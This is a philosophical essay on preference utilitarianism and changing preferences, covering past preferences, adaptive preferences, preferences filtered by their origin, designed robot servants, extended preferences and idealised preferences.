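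Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, asks whether preference utilitarians should count past preferences equally with present ones, and finds problems with every answer. If they never count past preferences, they can't justify this by saying that such preferences are impossible to satisfy. If someone wants Oxfam to receive his money next year, his wish is satisfied when Oxfam receives it, even if he has become selfish by then. They could say that only the pleasure of getting what one wants has value, but that would also exclude many present preferences, such as a father's wish that his daughters be happy whether or not he ever finds out.

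Suppose instead that utilitarians always count past and present preferences equally, so that only strength matters. Tom is deciding whether to sell the house he inherited, and doesn't mind either way. His sister used to be strongly opposed to selling and is now mildly in favour. Tom should then keep the house because of an objection she no longer has. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives a more extreme case, a choice between a world of living beings who have the experiences they want and an empty world that contains everything its dead inhabitants once wanted. On this view, we should choose the empty world if the dead wanted those things strongly enough.

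A compromise is also hard to justify. We can leave out wishes that people held only on the condition that they would go on having them, but Parfit's wish wasn't conditional in this way. We could count past preferences at a discount, but if satisfying preferences is what has value, it's unclear why a preference should matter less because it is old. Rønnow-Rasmussen concludes that preference utilitarianism has a serious problem here, and that seems right for a version that simply adds up preference satisfaction.

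Pettigrew thinks that past preferences sometimes deserve weight because the person now benefits from sacrifices made for them, a reason unrelated to the preferences' strength. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and she studied hard so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago her values changed, and now she wants to study physics. Friends invite her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place. Her earlier sacrifices helped her to get that place, so he thinks it is reasonable for her to give some weight to her old wish to be a musician. He compares her to a woman whose late grandmother put aside her own interests to educate her, and who gives weight to her grandmother's wishes when deciding whether to go to university.

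This argument is persuasive, but it supports a much weaker claim than the fixed-standard rule. Blandine may owe her earlier self something without having to judge her whole life by that self's preferences. A boy who merely daydreamed about driving trains has given nothing up, so under this argument his daydream has no weight when he chooses a career as an adult.

Bill has been proud all his life to face death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one, which looks like better evidence that older preferences have authority. But Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values have not really changed, and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, another lifelong atheist, who is converted by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a visit to Rome and fatally injured on her way home. Few people would object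 to her calling a priest. The comparison suggests that what Bill still values matters much more than how long he has valued it.

Before the treatment, the woman's original preferences, u_old, seem to have more authority than Parfit's past wish to be a poet, but perhaps only because she holds them now.

### Being glad afterwards

If preferences lose authority when people abandon them, perhaps we should judge outcomes by the preferences people end up with. Those preferences are a single fixed set only if the change will happen whatever we do, as with some effects of ageing. In the woman's case, this standard would seem to favour the treatment, but if her family moves her home, her final preferences will be u_old, so the standard again depends on the choice.

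Judging by final preferences can also give odd results when those preferences will be the same whatever we do. Pettigrew describes a writer who will badly want to have written a novel the whole time she is working on it, but will probably stop caring once she finishes. The book is worth little by her final preferences, yet it would be harsh to call her irrational for writing it.

People do appeal to their later preferences in everyday decisions, though. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding one evening whether to work on her paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad the next day, and took this as a good reason to work. A fourteen-year-old thinking of having a baby could reason the same way. If she has the baby, she will love the child and be glad she did. Most people would still say she should wait.

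Harman traces both arguments to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says that if you reasonably believe you will later reasonably prefer something, and will then be in no worse a position to know or evaluate the matter, you should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because the standard for beliefs is always the truth, which stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because whom we love can change. The mother's preference for having had her child is reasonable because she loves that child. At fourteen she doesn't love the child yet, so she doesn't have that reason.

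The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would love the child she had later. Harman denies that this is the whole problem, because then either choice would be reasonable, and having a baby at fourteen isn't. Asking which choice would make someone more glad doesn't help either. Mary has four children and can barely cope, and a fifth would make all of them considerably worse off. If she had a fifth child, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas she would be only moderately glad not to have had one. The stronger feeling would follow the worse choice, so utilitarians, who count preferences by strength, should be wary of comparing the choices this way.

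Later gladness can still be good evidence. Harman would have been glad to have worked on her paper because working was the better option. Gladness is poor evidence if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from love for someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Similarly, the woman's family can't learn from her later gladness whether to choose the treatment, because the treatment would make her glad to stay however good or bad staying was for her. Howard (2015) argues in *Transforming Others* that there are limits to justifying a decision that changes someone else by saying they will be glad of it.

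A preference utilitarian cannot adopt all of Harman's explanation, however. Harman holds that one outcome can be better in every way a person should care about, even if that person reasonably prefers another. Preference utilitarians have no measure of how good an outcome is apart from people's preferences. Harman herself notes that, on her view, later gladness is at most a sign that a choice was right, whereas on a desire-satisfaction view, the satisfied desires that result from a choice help make it right.

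Pettigrew uses only preferences to diagnose what is wrong with "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. He says it ignores what the person wants now and also makes the wrong comparison. It compares both options by the preferences she would have after choosing one of them. He thinks we should instead compare how highly she would rate the first option if she had chosen it with how highly she would rate the second if she had chosen that. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate. Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer the chocolate, so "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning favors the second menu. But the first is obviously better.

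The example shows that regret and gladness can mislead us even when love is not involved. But comparing the ratings of two later selves requires a common scale, which the fixed-standard rule did not need. Pettigrew also concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always deeply mistaken, even about going for a run. This seems too strong. Someone who will be glad she went for a run usually wants much the same things before and after it, so her later gladness is a good guide to what she wants now.

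### Resisting a change in one's values

A person's current preferences have a special role because she acts on them. The treatment is much the worse option by u_old, so the woman has a reason to refuse it. More generally, someone who wants a thing for its own sake will usually do less to bring it about if she stops wanting it or acquires new wants that compete for her time and money. Her present values therefore give her a reason to keep them. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if you would accept any change in your values to get more of what you would then want.

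Some people go further and bind their future selves. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. Fernando reasons as Wei Dai's AI does when it fixes its sum at T0, but his reasoning is easier to accept because he is binding only himself and only a small part of his money.

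A person's present values can also give them reason to change those values. Some wishes matter to a person only if they will still have them later. Someone who wants to marry only if he would still want to be married, for example, has no reason to protect that wish. Many other wishes don't have this condition, such as Bykvist's wish to be honest and healthy in the future even if he has become dishonest and lazy by then.

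A new preference can also help satisfy an old one. A man who wants to be a diplomat but finds papers on foreign policy boring would read more of them if he came to enjoy them for their own sake. He would take a small risk, since the interest might outlast the ambition and compete with whatever he wants next. People may also agree to change their preferences in a bargain that gives them more of what they want now. Someone unsure what she really cares about may welcome a change that comes from understanding it better.

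Future preferences may also have some authority of their own. Parfit thought that theories that base reasons on desires cannot explain why future reasons should matter now. Shemmer agrees that they sometimes matter in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*. If so, a person's reason to resist a change is not always decisive, even when none of these exceptions applies.

The reason also lasts only as long as the preferences do. Suppose a doctor treats the woman against her will, and a year later her family finds a way to reverse the treatment and bring her home. By her new preferences, she has as good a reason to refuse the reversal as she had to refuse the treatment. If we use the preferences she has before each decision, we would reject the treatment beforehand and also reject its reversal a year later. If we keep using u_old, we may have to reverse the treatment over her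 objections, even after twenty contented years. Someone who still favors u_old a year later can hardly argue that it reflects what she wants now. They are more likely to object to how she got u_new, which the doctor forced on her.

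## Discounting preferences because of how they arose

Many people would say preferences a doctor has forced on someone should count for less, or for nothing. Filtering preferences by their origins might avoid an awkward result of the fixed-standard rule. Parfit lost his wish to be a poet in the ordinary course of growing up, so we could judge his later life by what he had come to want. The woman lost her wish to go home because of the doctor, so we could ignore u_new and keep using u_old. To apply such a filter, we have to decide which origins disqualify a preference and what to do with the preferences we disqualify.

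### Vallentyne's unauthorised welfare

Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, focuses on how to treat suspect preferences, such as malicious, envious or racist ones. A person's full utility function covers everything that contributes to her welfare, whatever its source. A moral theory may set a standard for utility functions, and Vallentyne calls a function that fails this standard unauthorised. The theory then also supplies a reconstructed utility function that meets the standard.

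He leaves open which standard to use, and it can concern either the content of preferences or their history. For example, a theory might accept someone's extreme sensitivity to small differences in resources if she was born with it, but not if she cultivated it. Accepting preferences people could not help and disqualifying those they chose makes sense if the worry is that people will develop expensive tastes at others' expense, but it is the reverse of what the woman's defenders want. Someone worried about manipulation would trust the preferences people chose and distrust those imposed on them.

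Vallentyne uses two cases to argue that we should neither count unauthorised welfare in full nor ignore it. Robert can play Maria either disco or opera, and she likes only disco. He enjoys both equally, but he also enjoys making her listen to music she dislikes. Disco gives each of them 60 units of welfare. Opera gives Maria 0 and Robert 120, half of it from her displeasure. The totals are equal, so a utilitarian who counted everything would allow either. Vallentyne thinks opera would be wrong, because Maria would lose 60 units only to satisfy Robert's malice.

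In the other case, Maria also has a meddlesome wish that Robert should listen to opera, so strong that opera gives her 70 overall. If we ignored all suspect welfare, we would have to play disco, although both of them would be better off with opera. Vallentyne concludes that unauthorised welfare should count, but not at other people's expense. For utilitarians, his rule has three steps:

1. Find the options with the highest total of reconstructed utility.
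2. Exclude any option that gives at least one person less full utility than every option found in step 1 would give that person.
3. Of the options that remain, choose one with the highest total of full utility.

In the first case, step 1 selects disco, and step 2 excludes opera because it would leave Maria with 0 when disco would give her 60. In the second case, opera makes nobody worse off, so it passes step 2 and wins step 3 by 190 to 120.

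### The rule applied to the woman's two lives

Vallentyne assumes that each person has one full utility function, so we first have to decide what the woman's full utility is when her preferences differ between lives. The natural choice is to score each life by the preferences she has in it. Suppose that those scores are on a common scale, and that the theory disqualifies preferences imposed by a treatment and reconstructs her utility function by restoring her old ones.

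| | Reconstructed utility | Full utility |
|---|---|---|
| Life A: home, preferences unchanged | 6 | 6 |
| Life B: away, preferences altered | 1 | 9 |

Step 1 selects life A. Step 2 does not exclude life B, since the woman's full utility there is 9, more than 6. Step 3 then selects life B. So the rule favours the treatment even though its results count as unauthorised under the theory.

Different numbers would not help. If an action affects only one person, no other option can give her more full utility than the one where hers is highest, so that option always survives step 2 and wins step 3. The filter makes a difference only when someone else would lose. Suppose the woman's brother gets 5 if she comes home and 3 if she stays away. The full totals are 11 for life A and 12 for life B, so the plain sum favours the treatment. But life A wins step 1 by 11 to 4, and step 2 excludes life B solely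 because it leaves her brother worse off, so the woman goes home.

The rule is reasonable for sadists and meddlers because their suspect preferences threaten other people. But a manipulated person is the one who needs protection, and under the rule her new satisfaction counts as a gain with no loss to anyone.

Discounting preferences by their origin is also hard to combine with a ranking of outcomes. In an appendix, Vallentyne describes three people who care only about how much richer they are than the poorest of them. The theory does not count this attitude as authorised, and uses each person's own money as their reconstructed utility.

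| Option | Money | Full utility |
|---|---|---|
| x | 60, 60, 60 | 0, 0, 0 |
| y | 60, 40, 30 | 30, 10, 0 |
| z | 40, 40, 70 | 0, 0, 30 |

With all three options available, x wins step 1, nobody is worse off under y or z than under x, and y wins step 3 with a total of 40. If x becomes unavailable, z wins step 1 by 150 to 130. Step 2 then excludes y because it would leave the third person with 0, when z would give her 30, so we have to choose z. No single ranking of the options can produce both choices. Vallentyne replies that a limit on what we may ask one person to sacrifice can reasonably depend on the alternatives. This is a fair defence of a rule about permissible actions, but preference utilitarianism is a view about which outcome is best.

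A stricter filter would ignore unauthorised preferences and give life B a score of 1, so the woman's family should move her home. But ignoring preferences would not be enough if the doctor had erased her wish to go home and put nothing in its place, because she would have no new preference to ignore. To object to the erasure, we would have to count a wish that she no longer has.

### The fox and the grapes

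People can also lose a wish because of their circumstances, without a doctor removing it. Jon Elster presented this as a problem for utilitarians in *Sour grapes* (1982), an essay in the Sen and Williams volume that also reprinted Harsanyi's essay. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a social choice if the wants come from "a process that preempts the choice". His book, also called *Sour Grapes* (1983), discusses the question using La Fontaine's fable of a starving fox who cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them sour. A utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he is convinced that he can't have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive preferences.

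The fable can be read in two ways. If the fox has only formed a false belief about the grapes, he still likes sweet fruit, and a preference utilitarian can say that he would want these grapes if he knew the truth. His case is then like that of Ron, who asked for the wrong medicine. If the fox no longer likes even sweet grapes, his preference has changed, and correcting his beliefs will not restore the old one.

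Elster does not object every time people adjust their wants to what is possible. His chapter opens with the prayer used by Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for the serenity to accept what one cannot change. He contrasts adaptation with character planning, in which someone knows her options are limited and deliberately cultivates wants she can satisfy. A fox who knew the grapes were out of reach and taught himself to enjoy blackberries would be planning his character. So would the woman, if she knew she could never afford to go home and asked for the treatment herself.

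Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of this contrast in Elster's work and thinks that none of them succeeds:

- Elster calls adaptation purely causal and planning consciously engineered. But deliberate planning has causes too.
- He says that adaptation happens behind the person's back. But so do many harmless changes, since people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy.
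- He says that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas preferences about preferences guide planning. But a wife in a chauvinistic society may want to have only obedient wishes, and this higher-order preference may itself be an adaptation.

Colburn proposes instead that adaptation involves covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as she is unaware that it does. The fox cannot go on rejecting the grapes for their sourness once he sees that he calls them sour because he can't reach them. In Colburn's other example, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience want ice cream in the interval. They would say they want it because ice cream is good, but an observer would point to the frames. Character planning is never covert, because the planner knows what she is doing.

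### Tests of process

Colburn objects to covert influence because it undermines autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. People decide for themselves when they would judge their aims valuable on reflection and nothing distorts that reflection. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Bruckner seems right if the question is whether a preference is worth satisfying. Someone may take up the cello because of a hidden wish to outdo her sister and still come to love it.

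The test also misses influences that are forced but not hidden. The doctor could tell the woman exactly what he did, and she might still want to stay. Colburn can accept this, since he says only that covert influence is one thing that undermines independence. But we would then need another test to explain what was wrong with the treatment.

Consent is an obvious test of whether a preference has an acceptable origin. It distinguishes a treatment the woman asked for from one the doctor forced on her. However, nobody consents to the upbringing that gave them their first preferences, so requiring consent in every case would disqualify almost everything people want. We could require consent only when one adult deliberately changes another's preferences. Even then, the woman might agree to the treatment only because her family refused to pay for the move, and it is unclear whether her preferences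 would then have an acceptable origin.

Another test is whether the person endorses the preference now, after reflecting on it. Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as fully rational, and uses the person's own appraisal to separate these from the irrational ones. Using this test respects people who have thoughtfully adapted to their circumstances. It would also allow a preference with a bad origin to become the person's own. But the woman would probably pass the test after her treatment, since she would reflect with her new preferences, and if she did not, the doctor could adjust the treatment until she did.

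*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele that supports looking at a preference's history instead. Ann is an industrious student, and another student, Beth, is thriving in a more relaxed way. Their dean hypnotises Beth to make her psychologically like Ann. The two now want much the same things and would presumably endorse them equally, but it is natural to think that only Ann is autonomous. If so, whether someone holds a preference autonomously depends on more than its content and her present attitude to it.

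### Tests of content

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum discuss adaptive preferences mainly in connection with poverty and the oppression of women. Sen's examples include "the hopeless beggar", "the dominated housewife" and "the hardened unemployed", who learn to take pleasure in small mercies. If we judged their lives by how satisfied they were, we might conclude they needed little help. Sen and Nussbaum therefore think public policy should consider people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be.

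Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, points out that Sen's people are often unlike the fox. Many of them know they are suffering and work hard to suppress it, so a test for unconscious adaptation would miss them. Process tests can also pick out the wrong people. Most women who would prefer not to undergo genital cutting have perhaps never thought about it, but nobody thinks we should distrust their preference. Another woman may choose cutting after careful thought, because she needs it to marry and needs to marry to live securely. Her reasoning is sound, yet many people would hesitate to take her choice as evidence that she has been treated justly.

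These cases suggest that people's suspicions often depend more on what someone has come to accept than on how they came to accept it. A test of content might therefore disqualify any preference for going without food, safety or education, however the person acquired it. Such a test would handle Sen's examples well, but it would not help in the case of the woman far from home, because wanting to live in one city rather than another is unobjectionable in itself.

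A preference utilitarian also has to explain where the test comes from. If food and education are good for people only because they want them, then not wanting them cannot show that someone's preferences are defective. If they are good for her even if she does not want them, we are using an objective list to overrule her preferences. This may be the right thing to do, but her own preferences are then no longer the final standard.

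### Reasonable adaptation and the charge of insult

Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that when an adaptive preference is objectionable, something other than the adaptation explains why. The beggar's contentment, for instance, troubles us because he is hungry, and it would trouble us just as much if he had been born content. Most people also fit their hopes to their opportunities without any obvious loss. Someone who fails to get into medical school and comes to love teaching has adapted, but it would be strange to say that her love of teaching counts for less.

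Eftekhari, in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, replies that some adaptive preferences do involve a distinctive mistake, because people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. The fox would make this mistake if he used to call unripe grapes sour and now applied the word to any grapes too high to reach. This could explain why the fox seems irrational and the teacher does not. But it covers only preferences that rest on reasons, and the woman's treatment makes her want to stay for its own sake.

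A further objection is that discounting adaptive preferences insults the people who have them. Serene Khader and other feminist philosophers have criticised Western writers for treating women in poorer countries as dupes of patriarchy whose preferences can be ignored. Elizabeth Barnes makes a similar complaint about disability. Disabled people generally rate their lives much more highly than non-disabled people expect, and many refuse cures. Barnes warns that theories of adaptive preference, if misapplied to dismiss such testimony, "can simply entrench pre-existing biases".

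The complaint is particularly serious for preference utilitarians. To dismiss a deaf woman's preference for her own life because deafness is a misfortune, they would have to know that it is a misfortune for her, and on their view they can learn this only from her preferences. If they asked instead what she would want had she always been able to hear, they would need a reason to treat a hearing woman as the neutral judge, since her preference for hearing has also adapted to the life she has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), research and testimony have established beyond serious dispute that a great many disabled people lead rewarding lives. Most philosophers now argue about whether disability tends to make life worse to some degree, and few treat it as a tragedy.

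Begon thinks we can keep the concept of adaptive preferences without insulting anyone. If we always took contentment at face value, we would overlook mistreatment that nobody complained about. But adapting is often a rational response to unjust circumstances, in which case the fault lies with the circumstances. Nearly everyone also has some preferences whose causes they can't see. Begon therefore separates preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own well-being from those that are a poor guide to what society owes her. For example, a man who uses a wheelchair may be an excellent judge of how well his life is going, but his contentment may still be no reason to leave the town hall without a ramp.

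This separation answers much of the complaint, but it helps a preference utilitarian less, because she thinks that what society owes the man ultimately depends on how well it can satisfy preferences. She could still build the ramp because he would prefer having it, but she could not appeal to justice to build it against everyone's preferences.

### Beings designed to want to serve

Process tests usually compare a person's preferences with those she had before, or would have had without some interference. Beings whose makers gave them their first preferences have no earlier ones to compare. Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) defends designing intelligent robots that want to serve human ends. Bales argues against creating such servants if they have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake.

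Bales sets up the case so that the usual objections to slavery do not apply. The servants are roughly as intelligent as humans. They want only to serve, and they enjoy it. They have these desires from the start, so nobody has brainwashed them. They never have to act immorally and could leave whenever they liked. Bales still argues that making them would impair their autonomy, and that this gives us a strong, though not always decisive, reason not to make them.

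One of Bales's arguments concerns the content of the servants' desires. A servant wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and wants to cook because a human wants to eat. All its aims derive from someone else's. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife so devoted to her husband that she buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants. She seems to lack self-respect, and the servant is a more extreme case because it has no wishes of its own, while she presumably has some.

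This argument would not apply to a machine that simply loved folding laundry, since it would not care whether anyone wanted the laundry folded. For such machines, Bales objects that their makers chose their desires for the makers' own benefit. He does not object to every desire that has an outside cause, because human desires have outside causes too. On one account he considers, based on Mele's work, desires are objectionable if a being's makers implanted them so deeply that it could never shed them. Humans may be unable to shed their desire for food, but they can revise many of their other desires, whereas the servants have only desires they cannot shed. On this account, it would also be objectionable to give a being an unshakeable passion for astronomy and no other interests, even if nobody benefited. Bales prefers to say that an influence is illegitimate if it fails to respect the being's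 agency, as when its makers treat it as a tool.

Suppose Bales is right and we disqualify the desire to serve. Doing so still gives us no reason not to create the servants. If a servant's satisfied desires are worth 9 and the humans it helps gain 5, creating it adds 14 to the plain sum, and still adds 5 if we ignore the servant's desires because of their origin. The result is worse once the servant exists. If we ignore its every desire, it has no claim on us, and we could lock it away from the work it loves without counting this as a loss to it. Bales separates the ethics of creating servants from the question of how to treat those that already exist.

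Bales's case against creating willing servants depends on treating autonomy as a central good of a life, whether or not the being wants it. He supports this with Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life would be better than no life. But the child, unlike a willing servant, would presumably long to be free. Someone who counts only preferences can therefore fault the child's life for a frustrated desire that the servant doesn't have. Bales also admits that his view of autonomy, which takes into account a being's history and relations to others, is controversial.

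### Utilitarian reasons for a filter

Vallentyne suggests that respect for persons might justify his rule, and Bales appeals to respect for agency. Someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences are good cannot use either reason, so Zinke's doubt about giving existing preferences priority also applies to filtering preferences by their origin.

Utilitarians can still doubt that what people say or choose shows what they want. The housewife who says she needs nothing may want a great deal and have learned not to mention it. Begon notes that people's choices and apparent satisfaction can mislead us even when their statements about what they would want in other circumstances do not. A preference utilitarian should look past the housewife's words to her real wishes. But this corrects a mistake about what she wants, and gives no reason to discount wishes she really has.

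A utilitarian could also ignore imposed preferences to deter people from imposing them. If governments got no credit for making poor people content with poverty, they would have less reason to try. This is a good argument for a public rule, but applying the rule does harm each time. If we ignored the treated woman's new preferences and brought her home, she would score 2 by those preferences instead of 9. A utilitarian would accept the loss of 7 only if it prevented greater losses elsewhere, and would have no reason to accept it if the doctor had retired and nobody else knew about the treatment.

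Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, such as malice, from his utilitarianism because of their content, not their origin. The woman's wish to stay where she is harms nobody, so this exclusion does not cover it. J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, refused to exclude even malicious preferences. His position is harder to accept in the case of Robert and Maria, but it is consistent, and it rules out discounting preferences because of how they arose.

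The origin of a preference can matter directly to a preference utilitarian if the person who has the preference cares about it. Someone may want her tastes to come from her own experience, and be dismayed to find that an advertiser gave her one of them. Her preference about where her tastes come from is then a reason to discount that taste, but this reason does not apply if she does not mind.

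## Appealing to preferences about preferences and to idealised preferences

People also care about which tastes they have, wherever those tastes came from. A man who watches reality television every night may wish he enjoyed Handel instead. If wishes like this stay the same while ordinary tastes change, a preference utilitarian could use them as a standard. Another possible standard is what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. Both standards come from the person herself, so neither seems to need a list of goods or a rule about which origins disqualify a preference.

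### The artist and the banker

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, distinguishes two kinds of preference. Someone's limited preferences rank circumstances on the assumption that his tastes and values stay as they are. His extended preferences rank combinations of circumstances and tastes, such as being a poor artist who loves art or a rich banker who loves banking. (Philosophers also use extended preferences to compare the welfare of different people, an approach that Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, trace back to Harsanyi.)

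Two people can share the same preferences but differ in their preferences about preferences, or the reverse. Two gourmands may enjoy exactly the same dishes, although one of them would happily give up his taste for fine food to gain a taste for music. Two hedonists may both rank lives by how much pleasure they contain, although one enjoys only music and the other only food.

Extended preferences easily settle some cases of change. Suppose a hedonist planning her birthday dinner prefers fish now but will prefer steak by her birthday. Only her limited preferences change. Throughout, she ranks each combination of dinner and taste by the pleasure it gives, so she should book the steak house.

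Voorhoeve's main example is Paul, a struggling artist who thinks that a life devoted to art is better than any other, however successful. Voorhoeve gives a score of 1 to the life that Paul ranks highest, being a successful artist with an artist's preferences. The life he ranks lowest, being a struggling artist with a banker's preferences, gets 0. Paul's preferences among gambles determine the scores in between, which are 0.8 for his present life and 0.3 for being a successful banker with a banker's preferences. By his extended preferences, Paul should therefore avoid business school, even if it would give him new preferences that he could satisfy more fully.

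The scores u_old gives to the woman's two lives already represent extended preferences, because they depend on what she would want in each life.

### Why people care what they want

Voorhoeve thinks extended preferences matter because people's commitments depend on them. Someone committed to ending world poverty wants poverty to end and wants to go on wanting this. A loving partner tries to keep his love alive if it begins to fade. Someone indifferent to her own values would have no such commitments, and any unity of purpose in her life would not be her own doing. Voorhoeve says much the same about a person who ranks possible preferences only by how easy they are to satisfy. Such a person would presumably be glad to enter Zinke's preference adjustment machine.

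This is a good argument for counting extended preferences, since a theory that counted only limited ones could not explain what Paul would lose by becoming a contented banker. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, supports the same conclusion with an imaginary pill. The pill would make a happy person abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, but increase her lifetime well-being. If she would rather honour her present attachments, taking the pill could be worse for her.

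Extended preferences can also protect people from some kinds of manipulation. Suppose the doctor's treatment made the woman want to stay where she is, but she still thought it would be better to live at home and want to be there. She would then rank life A above life B both before and after the treatment, and her family could rely on that ranking. Parfit's addict likewise craves the drug but still prefers a life without it.

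### When extended preferences change

Extended preferences can change too. Paul might gradually acquire a banker's values through his friends' influence or the passing of time. If he then succeeded as a banker and had no regrets about the change, he might consider his new life the best possible one and score it at 1. Voorhoeve assumes that nobody coerced Paul or undermined his ability to think, and that his circumstances were not unduly limiting, so a filter on the origins of preferences would not disqualify his new ones.

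We could score each life by the extended preferences Paul would have in it. Becoming a banker would then raise his score from 0.8 to 1, if the two scores are comparable. But Paul the artist would disagree that this was an improvement. We would also value the things that might turn him into a banker above the things that would help him keep his love of art. We would therefore neglect his interest in having the preferences he wants, even though that interest was our reason for counting extended preferences.

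Alternatively, we could keep using the preferences Paul had as an artist. But then, as with reversing the woman's treatment after a year, we would have to say that Paul the banker would be better off with his old values back, although he would be sure he would be worse off. Voorhoeve thinks it is inappropriate to judge Paul by values he no longer holds.

A compromise would have some of both faults. Suppose we averaged the two sets of preferences, weighting each by how long Paul held it. If he had been an artist for 30 years and a banker for 10, we would have to say that evening classes in art appreciation would improve his life, even if he saw no value in them.

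The woman's treatment changes her extended preferences too, so they give us no independent way to choose between u_old and u_new.

### A public standard of welfare

Voorhoeve concludes that preference satisfaction is a poor public standard of welfare, meaning a measure for settling questions of justice among people with different values. He thinks such a standard should meet two requirements as far as possible. Each person should be able to recognise it as covering what she wants for herself and weighting each thing as she does. It should also avoid treating any one view of the good life as superior. Although preference satisfaction seems to meet both requirements, because each person supplies the content, no version of it can match Paul's view of his own welfare both before and after a change in his extended preferences.

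Voorhoeve suggests using a list of things people with different values can all recognise as important, such as health, leisure, wealth, family life and success in one's main projects. The list would also include the conditions people need to keep or develop the values they want. The usual objection is that such a list overrides people's own views of what is good for them. He replies that preference measures can't fully respect those views either, so the list may be as close as we can get to respecting them.

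The reply weakens the objection, but choosing the weights would bring back the original disagreement. Paul the artist would give little weight to wealth and a great deal to whatever sustained his love of art, while Paul the banker would do the opposite.

A preference utilitarian could also say that Voorhoeve asks too much, because a theory of welfare might be correct even if people did not recognise it as correct at every stage of their lives. This is a fair point about what a public standard requires, but the utilitarian would still have to say which of Paul's two rankings measures his welfare, and why.

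### Utilities over utilities

Pettigrew examines a more formal proposal, which he calls the Utility of Utility Solution. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested something close to it. A person's first-order utilities represent how much she values different ways the world might be, leaving aside her own values. Her second-order utilities represent how much she values having each possible set of first-order utilities. One way to combine them is to weight each first-order function by the second-order utility of having it:

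V(x) = w₁ × u₁(x) + w₂ × u₂(x) + …

Suppose that before the treatment the woman gives a weight of 0.9 to having u_old and 0.1 to having u_new, and that the two functions are on a common scale. Life A then gets 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6, and life B gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. If the treatment also reverses the weights, life A gets 2.4 and life B gets 8.2.

Pettigrew accepts the proposal's implications in some cases. Giang values seriousness in everything and gives no value to frivolity, but he would like to be a little less serious. His friend Gail has the balance he wants, and if he spent more time with her, his preferences would gradually become like hers. The proposal implies that he should see more of Gail, and this seems right.

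Pettigrew has two objections to using it more widely. The first is that second-order utilities often change together with first-order ones. Someone without children may be glad that she prefers not having them, and after becoming a parent, be glad that she prefers having them. We could use her third-order utilities to choose between her earlier and later second-order ones, but her third-order utilities might change too. Another person might always want the preferences he lacks. Without children, he prefers not having them but wishes he wanted them; as a parent, he would want them but wish he didn't. We would again have to choose between his present and future second-order utilities.

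Pettigrew's other objection is that, even if second-order utilities stay the same, he sees no general reason why the higher-order preference should take priority. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C has to revise one of these opinions, but it could be either. Similarly, the man who watches reality television could learn to prefer Handel, or he could stop wishing that he did. He might even dislike himself for having such a snobbish wish.

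This second objection is weaker against Voorhoeve's version, because extended preferences are rankings of circumstances and tastes together. The man's enjoyment of television and his wish to enjoy Handel can both affect how he ranks whole lives, and neither automatically overrides the other. The first objection applies equally to both versions.

### Full information and sound reasoning

We could instead correct a person's preferences before using them. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, measures a person's welfare by how far her "ideally considered preferences" are satisfied. These are the preferences she would have after thorough deliberation with full relevant information, in a calm mood, thinking clearly and making no errors. He counts only what she wants for her own benefit and for its own sake. Voorhoeve has this account in mind and assumes that Paul's preferences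 are ideal in this sense both as an artist and as a banker.

Arneson also allows for the difficulty of changing people. A man's first-best preferences are those he would have if deliberation could correct his tastes without any difficulty or expense. His second-best preferences are adjusted for how strongly he would resist correction, how hard and expensive it would be to educate him, and whether anyone is likely to do it. His first-best preferences might include reading poetry. But if his taste for cheap thrills is fixed, a friend who wants to benefit him should probably give him a bottle of jug wine for his birthday rather than a volume of Shelley.

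This is sensible advice about presents, but it makes second-best preferences depend partly on how firmly someone has fixed a taste. If the doctor made the woman's wish to stay so firm that no argument could change it, her second-best preferences would have to allow for that wish.

Idealisation is more helpful when someone has changed her mind by thinking better. Arneson imagines a Buddhist who becomes a Hindu after deliberation that brings him closer to the ideal. Arneson would give his new values more weight than his old ones, so his welfare need not have fallen even if the new values are harder to satisfy. This is probably the best defence of using idealised preferences to judge a change, because it gives us a reason to side with the later self other than that he came later. Idealisation also settles simpler cases, such as Ron's request for the wrong medicine.

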